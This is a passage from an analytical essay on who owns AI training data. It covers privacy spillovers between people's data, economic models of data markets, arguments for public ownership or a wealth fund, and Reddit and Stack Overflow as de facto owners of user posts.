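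Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

In differential privacy, a smaller ε gives people stronger protection. With ε at 0.1, changing one person's record can make any result at most about 11 percent more likely.

To meet this standard in the example above, the company could add random noise to the count of 800, averaging ten in either direction, and might publish 793 or 812. Someone who saw the figure could learn almost nothing about whether a particular sharer had the condition. But the estimate for people with the trait would be 79.3 or 81.2 percent, so the company would score a refuser almost exactly as before.

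Kasy argues that differential privacy can even leave people worse off as a group. In his example, employers want to reject applicants who will have children or need to look after relatives, so applicants keep quiet about their plans. Then someone introduces a differentially private survey. Applicants all answer honestly because doing so poses no risk to any of them individually, and a model trained on their answers learns to predict care responsibilities from features that employers can see. Employers use the model to reject future parents. The applicants would have been better off if they had all kept quiet, but none of them had a reason to. Kasy compares the survey to compensating people for climate change by subsidizing their carbon emissions, which benefits each person but increases the total damage.

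This conflicts with *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which lists differential privacy among the tools for dealing with harm from inference. Kasy's argument is stronger. Differential privacy limits what a company can learn from a person's own record, which is valuable if she fears a leak, but not what it can learn about her from everybody else's records, which is what causes the harm here. Two other tools on the list would help the applicants. A law could forbid employers to use the prediction, or the company could delete the features that make it possible.

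Viljoen thinks comparisons with pollution leave out an important difference. A factory would get rid of its smoke if it could do so for free, but a company that sells predictions wants to keep its inferences about other people because its customers pay for them. This makes it harder to find an equivalent of a chimney filter, which would remove the harm and leave the business intact.

### Why the price of data falls

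Other people's data also weakens a person's bargaining position. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a platform that buys data from two users to predict their preferences. Each unit of information about either user is worth 1 to the platform. The first user values his privacy at one half per unit, so he sells. The second values hers much more, but she is so similar to him that the platform can learn nearly everything about her from his data. She has little left to protect, so she will sell for almost nothing. Her data also reveals his preferences, so he can't charge much either, and the platform gets both sets of data for a price close to zero.

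On this account, users' readiness to give up their data is weak evidence that they don't care about privacy, because the second user cares a great deal and still sells for almost nothing.

In another version of the example, both users value their privacy equally, at *v* per unit, and their data is a noisy measure of their preferences. The platform has to pay *v*/2 to buy data from only one of them. If their preferences are perfectly correlated, it can buy from both for a total of *v*/3, so two people's data costs less than one person's. The platform will buy as long as *v* is below 4, even though the exchange destroys value whenever *v* is above 1.

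In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a data market works well if the people who value their privacy highly are unlike everyone else, because then nobody else's data reveals anything about them. It works badly when they resemble people who are willing to sell their data. In some of those cases, closing the market would raise total welfare, and this can be true even when the correlations between people's data are fairly weak. Competition between platforms does not solve the problem and may make it worse.

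They also propose that a trusted mediator collect everyone's data and remove whatever the sellers' data reveals about people who don't want to sell, before passing the rest to the platform. But the mediator needs the refusers' data to know what to remove, so even someone who wants nobody to have her data would have to hand it over.

### Helpful and harmful spillovers

In the model by Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020), in *The Economics of Social Data*, an intermediary buys data from consumers and sells it to a firm that sets prices. Other people's data affects a consumer in two ways. It helps her to find out how much a product is worth to her, as reviews do, and it helps the firm to find out how much she would pay. The net effect on her is

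½ [*G*(all) − *G*(own)] − ⅜ *G*(others)

where *G* is the share of the variation in willingness to pay that a set of data explains. The first term is her gain from learning more than she knew already. The second is her loss from what the firm learns about her.

If a great many consumers have the same tastes, their pooled data explains nearly all the variation, with or without hers. *G*(all) and *G*(others) are then both close to 1, and the formula reduces to ⅛ − ½ *G*(own). Other people's sharing helps her only if her own information explained less than a quarter of the variation. That might be true for a new kind of gadget she doesn't understand, but it is unlikely for coffee she has bought for years. In the case of the coffee, the data mostly helps the firm charge her as much as she is willing to pay.

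The intermediary pays each consumer ⅜ [*G*(all) − *G*(others)], which compensates her only for what her data adds to everyone else's. As the number of consumers grows, this payment falls towards zero and total payments stay below a fixed limit, while the intermediary's revenue grows in proportion to the number of consumers. These results depend on the data being anonymised, which the intermediary prefers. It makes more money selling market-level information than named profiles, because consumers demand less for data that can't be traced to them. Anonymisation also takes the data outside data protection law when it is cheapest to collect.

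Bergemann and colleagues conclude that giving consumers control over their data is "insufficient" to ensure that it is used efficiently. Unlike Acemoglu and colleagues, they find that people may also share too little. Suppose patients have different needs for a treatment but all misjudge its risks in the same way. They could correct the mistake by pooling their data. But the intermediary can't infer one patient's needs from another's, so it can't get the data cheaply and wouldn't profit from the exchange.

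This seems to contradict Jones and Tonetti, in whose model consumer ownership comes close to the best achievable result. The difference lies mainly in what companies do with the data. In Jones and Tonetti's model, they use it to improve their products. Data from one company's self-driving cars could make every other company's cars safer, and software for diagnosing skin cancer improves when it learns from images of all patients instead of just one hospital's. The main danger in their model is therefore that data doesn't spread widely enough.

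Jones and Tonetti say they leave out price discrimination and insurers who turn away people with high health risks. These are among the main ways a company can use one person's data against another, and most of the remaining effects on other people are beneficial. The two models are more consistent than their conclusions suggest, since the market in *Too Much Data* is also efficient if nobody values their privacy more than the platform values the information.

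Neither set of assumptions fits data in general, or even one kind of data. A patient who sells her skin images to a hospital software company helps other patients, but if she sells the same images to an insurer, she may help it refuse cover to people like her. Because data is nonrival, she can easily do both, and Jones and Tonetti assume that consumers can't commit to a single buyer. Consumer ownership works so well in their model because consumers sell widely, but selling widely would also give the data to any buyer who wanted to use it against others.

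### Novels, voices and lungs

The objection is therefore strongest where companies or governments predict things about people and act on the predictions, as in hiring, insurance and policing. A lot of AI training has other purposes. Suppose a company trains a text generator on a thousand thrillers, and one novelist withholds hers. The other novelists have revealed nothing about her. They have helped build a product that competes with her and may cost her a lot of money, but people take business from each other in every market. A plumber who answers questions about boilers for free takes some work from other plumbers, and few people would let them veto his answers.

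The effect on prices carries over to novels better. If one thriller is about as useful for training as another, each author who grants a licence makes the remaining books less necessary, so an author who holds out can't expect much for hers. Her position is much like that of the second user in *Too Much Data*, except that she loses income rather than privacy.

Text also contains a lot of personal data, because people write about their relatives, colleagues and former partners. A woman who has never posted anything may still appear in a training set by name. The objection applies fully to her case, even though the company was trying to build a text generator.

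A few speakers of a small language could sell a company enough recordings to build speech-recognition software that works on all the others. If the police use the software to monitor phone calls, it will transcribe a speaker who refused to sell recordings as well as those who sold them. She also gets the benefits, such as dictation in her own language. Similarly, a diagnostic model trained on other people's lung scans can help a patient who withheld her own, and an insurer could use findings from the same scans to raise her premium.

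### Collective ownership or rules about use

If people's data choices affect each other this much, it may seem that they should own the data together. Viljoen explores the question with an example about household water. A company called Watercorp records every time someone boils a kettle or brushes their teeth. It might use the data to help people save water, sell it to advertisers and insurers, or nudge people towards a client's bottled drinks. Waterorg, the public authority in a drought-prone area, collects the same data to plan how to share water fairly. The driest and poorest districts have the most to lose if it plans badly.

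A system of individual rights treats Watercorp and Waterorg alike. Either may collect the data only if households agree or receive a fair price. Viljoen thinks this misses the important difference, which is that residents have a say in what Waterorg does. She imagines an objector, Cate, who worries about how Waterorg will use the data. Opting out won't help Cate, because Waterorg can estimate her consumption from similar households nearby. If many people opt out, the plans will get worse and the poor districts will suffer most. Viljoen concludes that Waterorg could legitimately make collection compulsory if everyone affected had a proper voice in its purposes, but that Watercorp's collection would remain objectionable even with consent.

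Kasy also wants the people whose data a system uses to decide collectively what it collects and what its goals should be, perhaps through citizens' panels.

Both arguments support a say in how data is used, which is different from ownership. The people who supply data are often not the people it affects. Adam and his fellow enthusiasts could own their tattoo website jointly, vote on every sale and still sell the pictures to TattooView. Ben would have no vote because he has no account. Collective control seems to suit Kasy's hiring example better, because the job applicants both supply the data and suffer from the predictions. Ownership would also bring a claim to income, but the horizontal argument doesn't support that claim. Ben's complaint is that the police detained him, and a share of TattooView's revenue would not address that.

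Rules about how data is used protect people whether or not they contributed any. For example, a ban on screening applicants by their predicted care responsibilities would cover someone who had never answered a survey, regardless of who owned the data.

Individuals could also have rights over predictions about them, instead of rights over the data they supply. *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (Sun, 2026) studies such a right. In its example, a customer values an insurance policy at either 3 or 1, and the insurer does best to charge 3 if it thinks the chance that she values it at 3 is above one third, and to charge 1 otherwise. Suppose a shop's data about other people raises the insurer's estimate of that chance from 30 to 35 percent. Her price triples, although she may never have visited the shop. A customer whose estimate instead falls from 35 to 30 percent pays less.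 If each customer can forbid the insurer to use other people's records in setting her price, those who would lose can refuse and those who would gain can accept. In Sun's model, this works better than either banning disclosure or leaving the market alone. Acemoglu and colleagues briefly suggest a similar right.

This gives supporters of the individual framing a good answer, within limits. Customers would need to know that an insurer was using other people's records to price them. The effect also depends on the seller's market power and disappears under perfect competition. Most importantly, the right works in Sun's model because each customer's own interest matches everyone else's. In a drought, those interests conflict, because the households that waste the most water have the best reason to refuse. The right also wouldn't work in police investigations, because every suspect could veto the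 evidence against him.

So some decisions have to be collective, such as whether to collect water data and which predictions to forbid as companies invent new ones. Legislatures already make similar decisions about censuses and infectious disease reporting, and they can do so without declaring that the public owns the data.

Collective decisions can also harm people like Ben and Cara, who may be in a minority. Most of Alice's street might vote for doorbell cameras, and Ben's town might vote for tattoo recognition. Viljoen recognises this risk, so she asks for special concern for some minority interests and for equal standing as well as votes. In practice, Ben probably needs a firm legal limit, such as a rule that police may not detain anyone because of a tattoo alone.

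## Arguments that training data belongs to everyone

One person's data affects other people, which gives the public good reason to make rules about it but doesn't make the public its owner. People who say that training data belongs to everyone usually argue from its origins. The American senator Bernie Sanders gives the clearest recent statement of this argument in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, a June 2026 essay. He writes that AI draws on books, songs, journalism, computer code, research and conversations "spanning generations", and he quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that AI models learned from our "collective experience, knowledge" and the "learnings of humanity". Sanders calls this knowledge a public resource "far more valuable than oil". He concludes that the public should share in the wealth this knowledge generates, through a fund that would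 hold half the stock of the largest AI companies.

With some steps filled in from other writers, the argument runs:

1. AI models draw on language, science and culture that people built up over many generations.
2. The value of this material appears only when a model combines a vast number of contributions, so no contributor can point to a separate part of that value as hers.
3. AI companies took the material from a shared pool and closed off what they made with it.
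4. When someone makes money from a shared resource, the people who share it are entitled to some of the money.
5. Therefore everyone owns the training data, or is at least entitled to a share of what it earns.

The conclusion that training data belongs to everyone contains two claims, that the public should own the data and that it should share in the returns. If the public owned the data, it could decide who may use it. A share in the returns would give people money or services without changing who controls the data.

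### What we inherit

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, and people drew political conclusions from it long before computers. In 1911 the British liberal L. T. Hobhouse wrote that a businessman who thinks he made his fortune by himself has forgotten the public order, skilled workers and earlier inventions he depended on. His best example was a building site in London, which is valuable because of the city and owes very little of its value to the landlord. Hobhouse admitted that in most other cases it is hard to separate what society contributed from what the individual did.

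Herbert Simon, a Nobel-winning economist who helped found the field of AI, compared incomes in rich and poor countries and concluded that "social capital", mostly stored knowledge, produces about 90 percent of income in the rich ones. He thought that all members of a society own this capital jointly, so one could defend a flat 90 percent income tax that returned the money to "its real owners". He calculated that a 70 percent tax would pay for every US government programme and leave about $8,000 a year for each inhabitant. Earners would keep 30 percent of their income, about three times the share that, by his rough guess, they had earned themselves.

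Alperovitz and Daly arrive at a similar figure in their 2008 book *Unjust Deserts*, and explain their reasoning in an interview with Lardner that has the same title. In 1957 the economist Robert Solow found that increases in labour and capital explained less than 13 percent of growth in the first half of the twentieth century. Alperovitz and Daly credit the rest to accumulated knowledge. They think that if Bill Gates had had to work out for himself everything he knew when he started Microsoft, he probably wouldn't have got much further than a Stone Age toolmaker, and that he deserves only that much. They also argue that if Gates had never been born, somebody else would have written similar software, just as Elisha Gray filed for a patent on the telephone on the same day as Alexander Graham Bell.

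These figures can't bear much weight. Solow's unexplained 87 percent includes inventions that people made during those decades, so it isn't all inheritance. The comparisons with poor countries and the Stone Age have a deeper problem. Suppose that output is knowledge multiplied by work:

*Y* = *K* × *L*

Simon's comparison is roughly that cutting knowledge (*K*) by 90 percent cuts output (*Y*) by 90 percent. But cutting work (*L*) by 90 percent has the same effect. If the loss from removing something measured how much it produced, knowledge and work would each have produced 90 percent of the output, for a total of 180 percent. The comparison shows that both are necessary, but not how to divide the proceeds. The same problem affects AI companies' argument that the money is theirs because there would be no model without their engineers.

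### Novelists, plumbers and other heirs

A more common objection is that the inheritance argument would apply to far more than AI. The Washington Examiner's *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab* (2026) agrees that everything people create draws on earlier human knowledge, but argues that this is also true of Sanders's three houses, and the public isn't entitled to take one. Similarly, a novelist writes in a language she didn't invent and borrows plots that are thousands of years old. If the use of inherited knowledge entitles the public to half of OpenAI, it seems to entitle the public to half of her royalties too.

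Most of the older writers would accept this. Simon wanted to tax everyone's income, and Alperovitz and Daly proposed a tax on the wealth of the richest 5 percent of households, whatever industry the money came from. But AI companies, novelists and plumbers already pay taxes. Anyone who wants a special charge on AI needs to show that AI companies owe more than other heirs do.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) suggest one difference in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, in reply to an objection from Robert Nozick. Nozick imagined neighbours who set up a loudspeaker system and take turns broadcasting entertainment, and he thought that someone did not owe the others a day's work just for having enjoyed the programmes. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI developers are not passive listeners, because they deliberately gather public knowledge on an industrial scale and make money from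 it. This reply distinguishes an AI company from Nozick's neighbour, but not from a novelist who spends two years in a library researching a historical romance.

AI companies train their models on most of the public internet, far more than any novelist draws on. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* cites an estimate by Kandpal and Raffel that the training material would be the largest cost of building a major model if companies had to pay for it. The estimate shows that companies received an enormous input without paying for it. It doesn't show what anyone deserves, since farmers would also pay a great deal to replace the rain and owe nobody for it. But unlike rain, the training material took people a lot of work to produce.

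The scale of AI also means that it can replace the people it learned from. *Dream machine* (2026) reports a Stanford study of an online image marketplace where, after AI-generated pictures arrived, the total supply soared, the volume of human-made pictures fell sharply, and buyers tended to prefer the AI ones. The study covers only one kind of market, where a customer who needs a picture of a beach may not care who made it. But if the same thing happens to translators and programmers, they will have a much stronger complaint against AI than a dead poet could have against a living poet who learned from their work.

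The returns from AI are also unusually concentrated. Many plumbers make a living from their knowledge of boilers, and none of them gets very rich from it, while a handful of companies own the leading AI models.

Scale, replacement and concentration are good reasons to ask more of AI companies than of novelists. They are differences of degree, though, and the last two concern AI's effects and have little to do with where the data came from. They support a higher charge on AI much as a large income supports a higher tax rate.

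### Debts to the dead

Even if AI companies owe something for what they inherited, they may not owe it to people alive today. Watson's review *Unjust Deserts* (2009) argues against Alperovitz and Daly that if past society produced today's wealth, the claim belongs to past society, whose members are dead. Sternberg's *The Knowledge Inheritance Theory of Distributive Justice* (2010) argues that their book is confused about what a gift is. Someone who inherits her aunt's piano doesn't usually owe the neighbours a share of what she earns giving lessons on it.

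Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that science is a continuing practice, in which people who draw on the common stock of knowledge are expected to add to it. On this view, AI companies have an obligation to the practice, which they can meet by publishing research or, if publication would be dangerous, by providing useful services. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think companies would meet it more fully by also funding the health and education of the people who will continue the practice. Watson also thinks we should pass on the benefits of our inheritance, but through gratitude and new work of our own, without redistributing capital.

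Daly's answer doesn't require a debt. Nobody alive created the inherited knowledge, so nobody deserves to benefit from it more than anyone else. This argument is attractive, but an equal claim could just mean an equal right of use. Everyone has an equal claim to Newton's laws, and anyone can use them for free, including engineers who get rich from building bridges. To justify an equal share of the money, Daly has to add that an equal right to use the inherited knowledge is not enough when only a few companies have the computers to train AI on it.

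### Grapes and wine

The second premise, that the value is a joint product, is true of most contributors but not all. Furendal (2024), in *Collective ownership of AI*, gives the example of Greg Rutkowski, a digital artist who posted fantasy pictures with detailed descriptions. The descriptions made his work so useful for training that image generators often imitated his style. A licence fee would suit Rutkowski but do little for people whose phones recorded their movements, because one person's records are practically worthless until a company combines them with millions of others. Furendal concludes that we should think of such data as a "digital commons" and stop trying to identify each person's contribution.

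However, joint production doesn't generally lead to joint ownership. The co-writers of a song share it because they set out to write it together. Wikipedia's editors could say something similar about their encyclopaedia, but a plumber who answered a question about a boiler didn't set out to build a chatbot with other people.

Under Roman law, if wine belonging to two people accidentally ran together in a vat, they owned the mixture jointly. If someone made wine from another person's grapes, the maker owned the wine because nobody could turn it back into grapes, although he might have to pay for them. Each text in a training set remains a separate file, so the set is unlike the mixed wine. The contributions become inseparable only during training, when the company turns them into a model. Under the Roman rule for winemaking, the company would therefore own the model but might have to pay the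 contributors for what it used.

People still seem to reason this way. *Who Owns That?* (2026), a study of 42 ownership disputes, notes earlier research in which even preschool children treated creative work on a thing as a reason for its ownership to change. This reasoning favours the AI companies on ownership, but it doesn't settle what they should pay for the materials.

When nobody can identify each person's contribution, the difficulty of dividing a payment is a reason to pay the contributors as a group. A company might argue instead that it owes nobody anything. But if a hundred people push a bus out of the mud, they have moved it together, even though nobody can say how far any one of them moved it.

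If training data is a joint product, the people who contributed to it have a claim, but some people have never written anything online. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh include indirect contributors too. They point out that AI depends on teachers, miners, transport workers and the taxpayers who fund universities, and argue that everyone who contributes to an effort should get something back. They acknowledge that most of these people were paid for their work, though they doubt that the wages were fair. Their argument therefore seems stronger for someone whose posts a company scraped without payment than for a train driver. They also argue that it's impossible to work out who contributed what, so the most practical option is to share the benefits with everyone. That is a sensible way to run a scheme, but it doesn't show that each person who receives a payment had a right to it.

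### Fences and rivers

Between about 1600 and 1800, English landowners fenced off land on which villagers had grazed animals, grown food and gathered firewood. Many people at the time considered this theft. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* also calls it theft, although it concedes that villagers' lives had been desperately poor and that some communities agreed to enclosure. The legal scholar James Boyle described the growth of intellectual property in the twentieth century as a second enclosure movement. The third premise is that AI companies are carrying out another enclosure by collecting what people shared on the web and selling access to the result.

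Furendal connects this with Thomas Paine, who argued in the 1790s that the earth is common property, so people who take parts of it for themselves must compensate everyone else by paying a "ground rent". Paine wanted every citizen to receive a sum of money at age 21. Bot Populi asks what the equivalent of this ground rent would be for AI companies.

An obvious objection to comparing data collection with the enclosure of common land is that a fence keeps villagers off the grass, while copying a web page leaves the original in place. Furendal imagines a sceptic who compares data to a river, where a company that builds a hydroelectric plant owns the electricity but others can still use the water to run their own plants.

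Furendal replied that later companies will have worse data to train on. Until about 2022, people had written nearly everything on the web. AI now generates a growing share of it, and chatbots threaten the income of the news sites that paid for much of the best writing. The first companies therefore had a unique chance to gather good data cheaply. He also feared that models trained on the output of other models would deteriorate. This part of his reply looks weaker than it did in 2024, because AI has improved very quickly since he wrote and a shortage of fresh human writing has not stopped it so far.

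The damage to the people who maintain shared resources is easier to see. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* describes a flood of poor machine-made submissions to open-source software projects, Wikipedia and scientific archives, all of which volunteers have to check. Wikipedia now prohibits nearly all contributions written with language models. AI also contributes to shared knowledge, including important new mathematics, and the article considers whether AI companies are more like firms that sell fertiliser to farmers. It rejects the comparison mainly because scholars mostly don't work for profit, while the companies hope to make fortunes. The profit motive seems less important than whether AI improves or harms the shared resources, and so far it has done both.

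A second reply to the sceptic concerns the electricity. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London who invented obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations. They took nothing from other doctors, but the forceps could have saved mothers and babies who died. Knowledge is nonrival, so sharing the design would have hurt only the family's business. In 1959, by contrast, Volvo let every other carmaker use its new three-point seat belt for free.

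This is a strong argument for access to AI, and it would be just as strong if the Chamberlens had drawn on nobody else's ideas. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) also argues for access, comparing AI to public libraries and pointing out that patents and copyrights eventually expire. *The Private Capture of Public Genius* (Armstrong, 2026) describes a precedent from 1956, when the US government made the telephone company AT&T license 7,820 patents to American firms for free. This led to almost $6 billion worth of new patents outside telecommunications. The public could use the inventions without owning any of AT&T. AI would be harder to open up completely, because running a large model takes scarce computers, and Garrido-Merchán classes the most powerful ones as highly rival.

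When common land in England was enclosed, villagers lost their living, even though the land belonged to a local lord and they only had rights to use it. An illustrator whose customers have switched to an image generator can make the same complaint. Her pictures are nonrival, meaning that one person's use leaves them available to everyone else, and they are all still on her website. But she no longer gets the money her customers used to pay her.

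### Data and oil

Sanders points out that Norway's oil fund is now worth more than $2 trillion, and that Alaska has paid its residents dividends from oil for decades. In *¿De quién es la inteligencia artificial?*, Dans (2026) asks why people readily accept sharing the wealth from oil but resist doing the same for a technology made from our conversations, pictures and shared culture.

The Washington Examiner answers that Norway and Alaska already controlled their oil. No government has a similar title to the contents of the web, where individual authors hold most of the copyrights. This is a good legal point, but it doesn't show what the law should be.

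The more important difference is that nobody made the oil. Equal shares seem fair because no Norwegian has a better claim to it than any other. But somebody wrote each novel and each answer about boilers, and on the labour argument that person has a better claim to it than the rest of us. Henry George, the nineteenth-century American reformer who wanted to tax land values, held that people own what they produce, while the value of land belongs to everyone. By his principle, a recent novel belongs to the novelist, but a language or an anonymous folk tale is much more like land. So the comparison works best for the oldest and most widely shared part of the training data, which everyone may already use for free.

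Oil also differs from training data in being rival. A barrel that one company burns is gone, so Norway has to decide who gets it and has little reason not to charge for it. Oil also doesn't stop forming if the state takes the proceeds, whereas people may write less if they expect the public to own what they write. That concern doesn't apply to a charge on models trained on existing writing.

The comparison with oil is more useful for thinking about windfalls. Jacobin's *The Criticisms of Bernie’s AI Wealth Fund Idea Don’t Hold Up* (2026) describes one of Sanders's aims as preventing a windfall by making AI companies pay for an input that everyone else produced. An oil company deserves a return on its drilling but not the whole value of the oil it finds. An AI company could likewise keep a good return on its engineering and computers and pay for the value that came from other people's work.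 For oil, a government can estimate the windfall by subtracting the cost of extraction from the market price of crude. Most training text has no market price, because companies took it without paying, so any charge would be partly a guess.

### Stolen from whom?

Sanders writes that some of the richest people in the world have essentially "stolen" the creative work of millions, and that it is time "to reclaim it". He then calls the same material the collective knowledge of humanity. These claims are hard to reconcile. If a novelist owned her book and a company stole it, the company should pay her, but a public fund would give her the same share as someone who has never written anything. If the book belonged to humanity, the company needed humanity's permission, not hers.

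Goetze (2024), in *AI Art is Theft*, concludes that image generators involve a kind of theft of artists' labour. *We Are All Creators* (2025) denies this, arguing that the systems learn patterns and do not copy. Both papers are about whether artists have been wronged. Sanders has a much larger group in mind. In a call with reporters that Fortune (2026) describes, he included the work in every tweet and email, though most people do not think of their emails as public property.

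Someone could defend Sanders by arguing that a fund is the only practical remedy when there are too many victims to find. When courts can't return small sums to victims, they sometimes give the money to a charity that helps similar people. The defense may be right for tweets, but it doesn't work for books, since Anthropic agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors, and the books covered by the settlement were identified.

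Public ownership of training data is easier to defend if it covers only the parts of a novel that the novelist shares with everyone else. She owns her wording, but the language and the conventions of the thriller are shared. A model trained on her novel learns from both. The company that trained it could therefore have wronged her by copying her text without permission and also owe the public for its use of the shared material. In that case, it should pay both, and a public fund would compensate only the public.

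### A company that pays for everything

If an AI company bought every text it used at a price the author thought fair, nobody could call its data stolen. The contributors to the joint product would have sold their parts, as a lumberjack sells timber to a ploughmaker. The company would still have inherited language and mathematics, and would owe whatever other businesses owe for them. It could still put illustrators out of work, keep its model secret and become very powerful.

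Power and job losses give the public a claim that has little to do with who owns the data. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that if technology executives are right about how many jobs AI will destroy, they can hardly complain that partial nationalisation is unfair. This argument would apply equally to a company that had paid for everything it used. Sanders wants the government to have voting shares and board seats so that it can block harmful decisions, and the best reason for this is that those decisions affect everybody. The scholars who devised his proposed tax, writing for the LPE Project, list revenue and a public voice in the companies as separate benefits.

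Furendal similarly concludes that the enclosure argument shows only that companies should compensate people, which a basic income could do while the companies remained privately owned. His stronger reason for collective ownership of AI is that companies could become powerful enough to undermine democratic institutions. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also distinguish between claims to benefit from a technology and claims to govern it. Nolan, in *An AI-Funded Sovereign Wealth Fund Is Dangerous*, agrees with Sanders that AI comes from all of us but would rather just tax the companies.

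Furendal sees a political advantage in the language of ownership. Many people regard a tax as taking what somebody else earned, but they accept that owners may collect a dividend. Workers who lose their jobs to AI might therefore prefer to be co-owners of the data that trained it. This argument is about persuasion, and calling the payment a dividend wouldn't make the workers owners.

Literal public ownership of the data would also have consequences that few of these writers seem to want, because ownership includes the right to exclude others. If the public owned a novel as soon as the novelist posted a chapter online, a majority could stop her from licensing it, or license it to a company she despised.

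## Who the "our" in "our data" refers to

A majority that could license a novel against the novelist's wishes would have to be a majority of some particular group. Elinor Ostrom identified eight principles that groups tend to follow when they manage a shared resource well for generations. Garrido-Merchán applies them to AI, and two are especially hard to meet for anyone who calls training data "ours". One is that both the resource and the group of people entitled to it must be clearly defined. The other is that most people affected by the group's rules must be able to take part in changing them.

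At least five groups could claim to be the owner:

| Group | Who is in | Who decides | What a dissenter can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A platform's users | Anyone with an account | The company | Leave, though her old posts usually stay |
| A profession | People who do the work, though often only paid-up members vote | A union or professional society | Resign and make her own deals |
| A people | Those whom the community recognises, often by descent | Tribal or community bodies | Argue from inside, since leaving may cost her part of her identity |
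| A nation | Citizens, and sometimes residents | A legislature | Vote, protest or emigrate |
| Humanity | Everyone | Nobody, unless governments act together | Very little |

These groups overlap. A Māori nurse in Sydney who answers medical questions on Reddit belongs to all five, so agreeing that her answers are "our data" doesn't settle which group "our" refers to.

### Reddit and Stack Overflow

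In practice, Reddit acts as the owner of its users' posts. Its terms leave copyright with the users but give the company a permanent licence that it can pass on to others, and it licenses the posts to OpenAI and Google. In October 2025 it also sued Perplexity, an AI search company, and three other firms over scraping, according to The Star's *Reddit's holiday-quarter forecast shows AI ad strategy paying off* (2025).

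Reddit and OpenAI have not published the price of their deal. International Business Times' *Reddit Is Reportedly Not Renewing an AI Deal With Google* (2026) covers reports from July 2026 that Reddit would not extend its $60 million-a-year deal with Google. Insider Monkey's *Reddit (RDDT) May Walk Away From Google's (GOOGL) $60 Million-a-Year Deal* suggests this may be because Google turns Reddit's discussions into answers that people read without visiting Reddit.

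This income looks small when divided among Reddit's users. In the third quarter of 2026, Reddit had 130.3 million daily users and earned $48 million from sources other than advertising, according to *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026). *Here's What I Got Epically Wrong About Reddit* (24/7 Wall St., 2025) describes this category as mainly content licensing to AI firms. The $48 million comes to about 37 cents per daily user for the quarter. Over the last four quarters, Reddit earned roughly $166 million in this category, or $1.27 per daily user.

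The answer also depends on who counts as a user. Emarketer's *Reddit posts 64% ad revenue jump, but Google dispute clouds outlook* puts weekly users at 514.6 million, which would lower the yearly share to 32 cents. If only one daily user in twenty wrote anything, and those writers split all the money, each would get about $25. These amounts are shares of what Reddit earns, not measures of what anyone's posts are worth to a model.

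Advertising brought in $847 million in the same quarter, or about $6.50 per daily user, so Reddit has a much stronger reason to keep visitors on its site than to sell their posts. It has been closing off ways for outsiders to read the site. It announced that its RSS feeds, which let people follow discussions from other software, would end on 13 November 2026. Public access to its API, which other programs use to read and post, is due to end in March 2027. MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026) notes that companies with existing agreements will keep their access. Vargas's *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* (2026) reports that Reddit also planned to test a version of the site that only logged-in users can read.

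Reddit's users have objected, but they have no vote. *Reddit to Remove RSS* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Jeff Johnson, a software developer who follows Reddit through its feeds and planned to leave when they ended. He most regretted that he would have to close the forum where he supports his customers. Volunteer moderators worried about losing tools they rely on. *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027* (Rijo, 2026) puts the number of registered apps at 14,000, and their developers now have to move them to Reddit's own platform. In *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down*, Heer (2026) complains that Reddit is not acting out of respect for its users' contributions and will not compensate them.

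An earlier and much larger protest took place in June 2023, when thousands of Reddit communities closed temporarily over new charges for using the API. The moderators had real power over the site for a few days, but most reopened their communities after Reddit warned that it could replace those who didn't.

Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, had a similar dispute in May 2024 after it announced a partnership with OpenAI. Some users tried to delete or deface their best answers. The site restored the answers and suspended some of the accounts. It had a fair argument, since removing a good answer also takes it away from everyone who would have found it by searching. The protesters had an argument too, because they had posted under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse an answer but requires credit. Credit is as hard to arrange for programmers as for novelists.

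Stack Overflow later asked people who downloaded its archive to promise not to train language models on it, while the company was selling the data for that use. It imposed the restriction in the name of its community, which had not voted on the restriction or the sales.

Platforms do some useful work as owners. Reddit can afford to sue Perplexity, which a plumber who has posted forty answers about boilers can't. But an agent who sued on the plumber's behalf would normally owe him part of the proceeds, or at least take his instructions. Other companies are also tightening control. Battelle (2026) reports in *Whose Data Is It, Anyway?* that LinkedIn has stopped letting users download their contacts' email addresses and job details, and that Google will require other companies' AI agents to register before they can read a customer's own email and documents. Both changes have a plausible security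 reason, but Battelle worries that people will come to depend on the platforms for anything they want to do with their own data.

If the users took over, they would have to decide who counts as a user. Someone who wrote a thousand answers and closed her account in 2015 contributed more than someone who joined yesterday just to browse. Readers also contributed, because their votes on answers show which ones are good. Giving each account one vote in decisions would put casual readers in charge, while allocating votes by number of posts would favour the most frequent posters, including spammers.

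### Professions

Members of a profession have a clearer common interest. Illustrators sell similar work to similar customers, and an image generator threatens them all in much the same way. Many professions also have a society or union that can speak to a company for its members.

It is less clear who else belongs to the group. Many of the pictures in a training set come from hobbyists, who don't belong to any society and may be happy for a model to learn from them. Beginners and established members may also want different things, and a famous thriller writer might prefer a ban on training while someone whose books have stopped selling would like the licence fee. If the society's decision binds only its members, a company can buy from everyone else, but if it binds the whole profession, the society is deciding what happens to books by people who never joined.

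For some data, a profession is the wrong group to be the owner. Radiologists could claim the written findings that go with lung scans, but patients would have good reason to object if radiologists alone decided who could use the scans. The plumber wrote his answers in his spare time, and a plumbers' trade association probably would not expect to own them.

### Thick and thin communities

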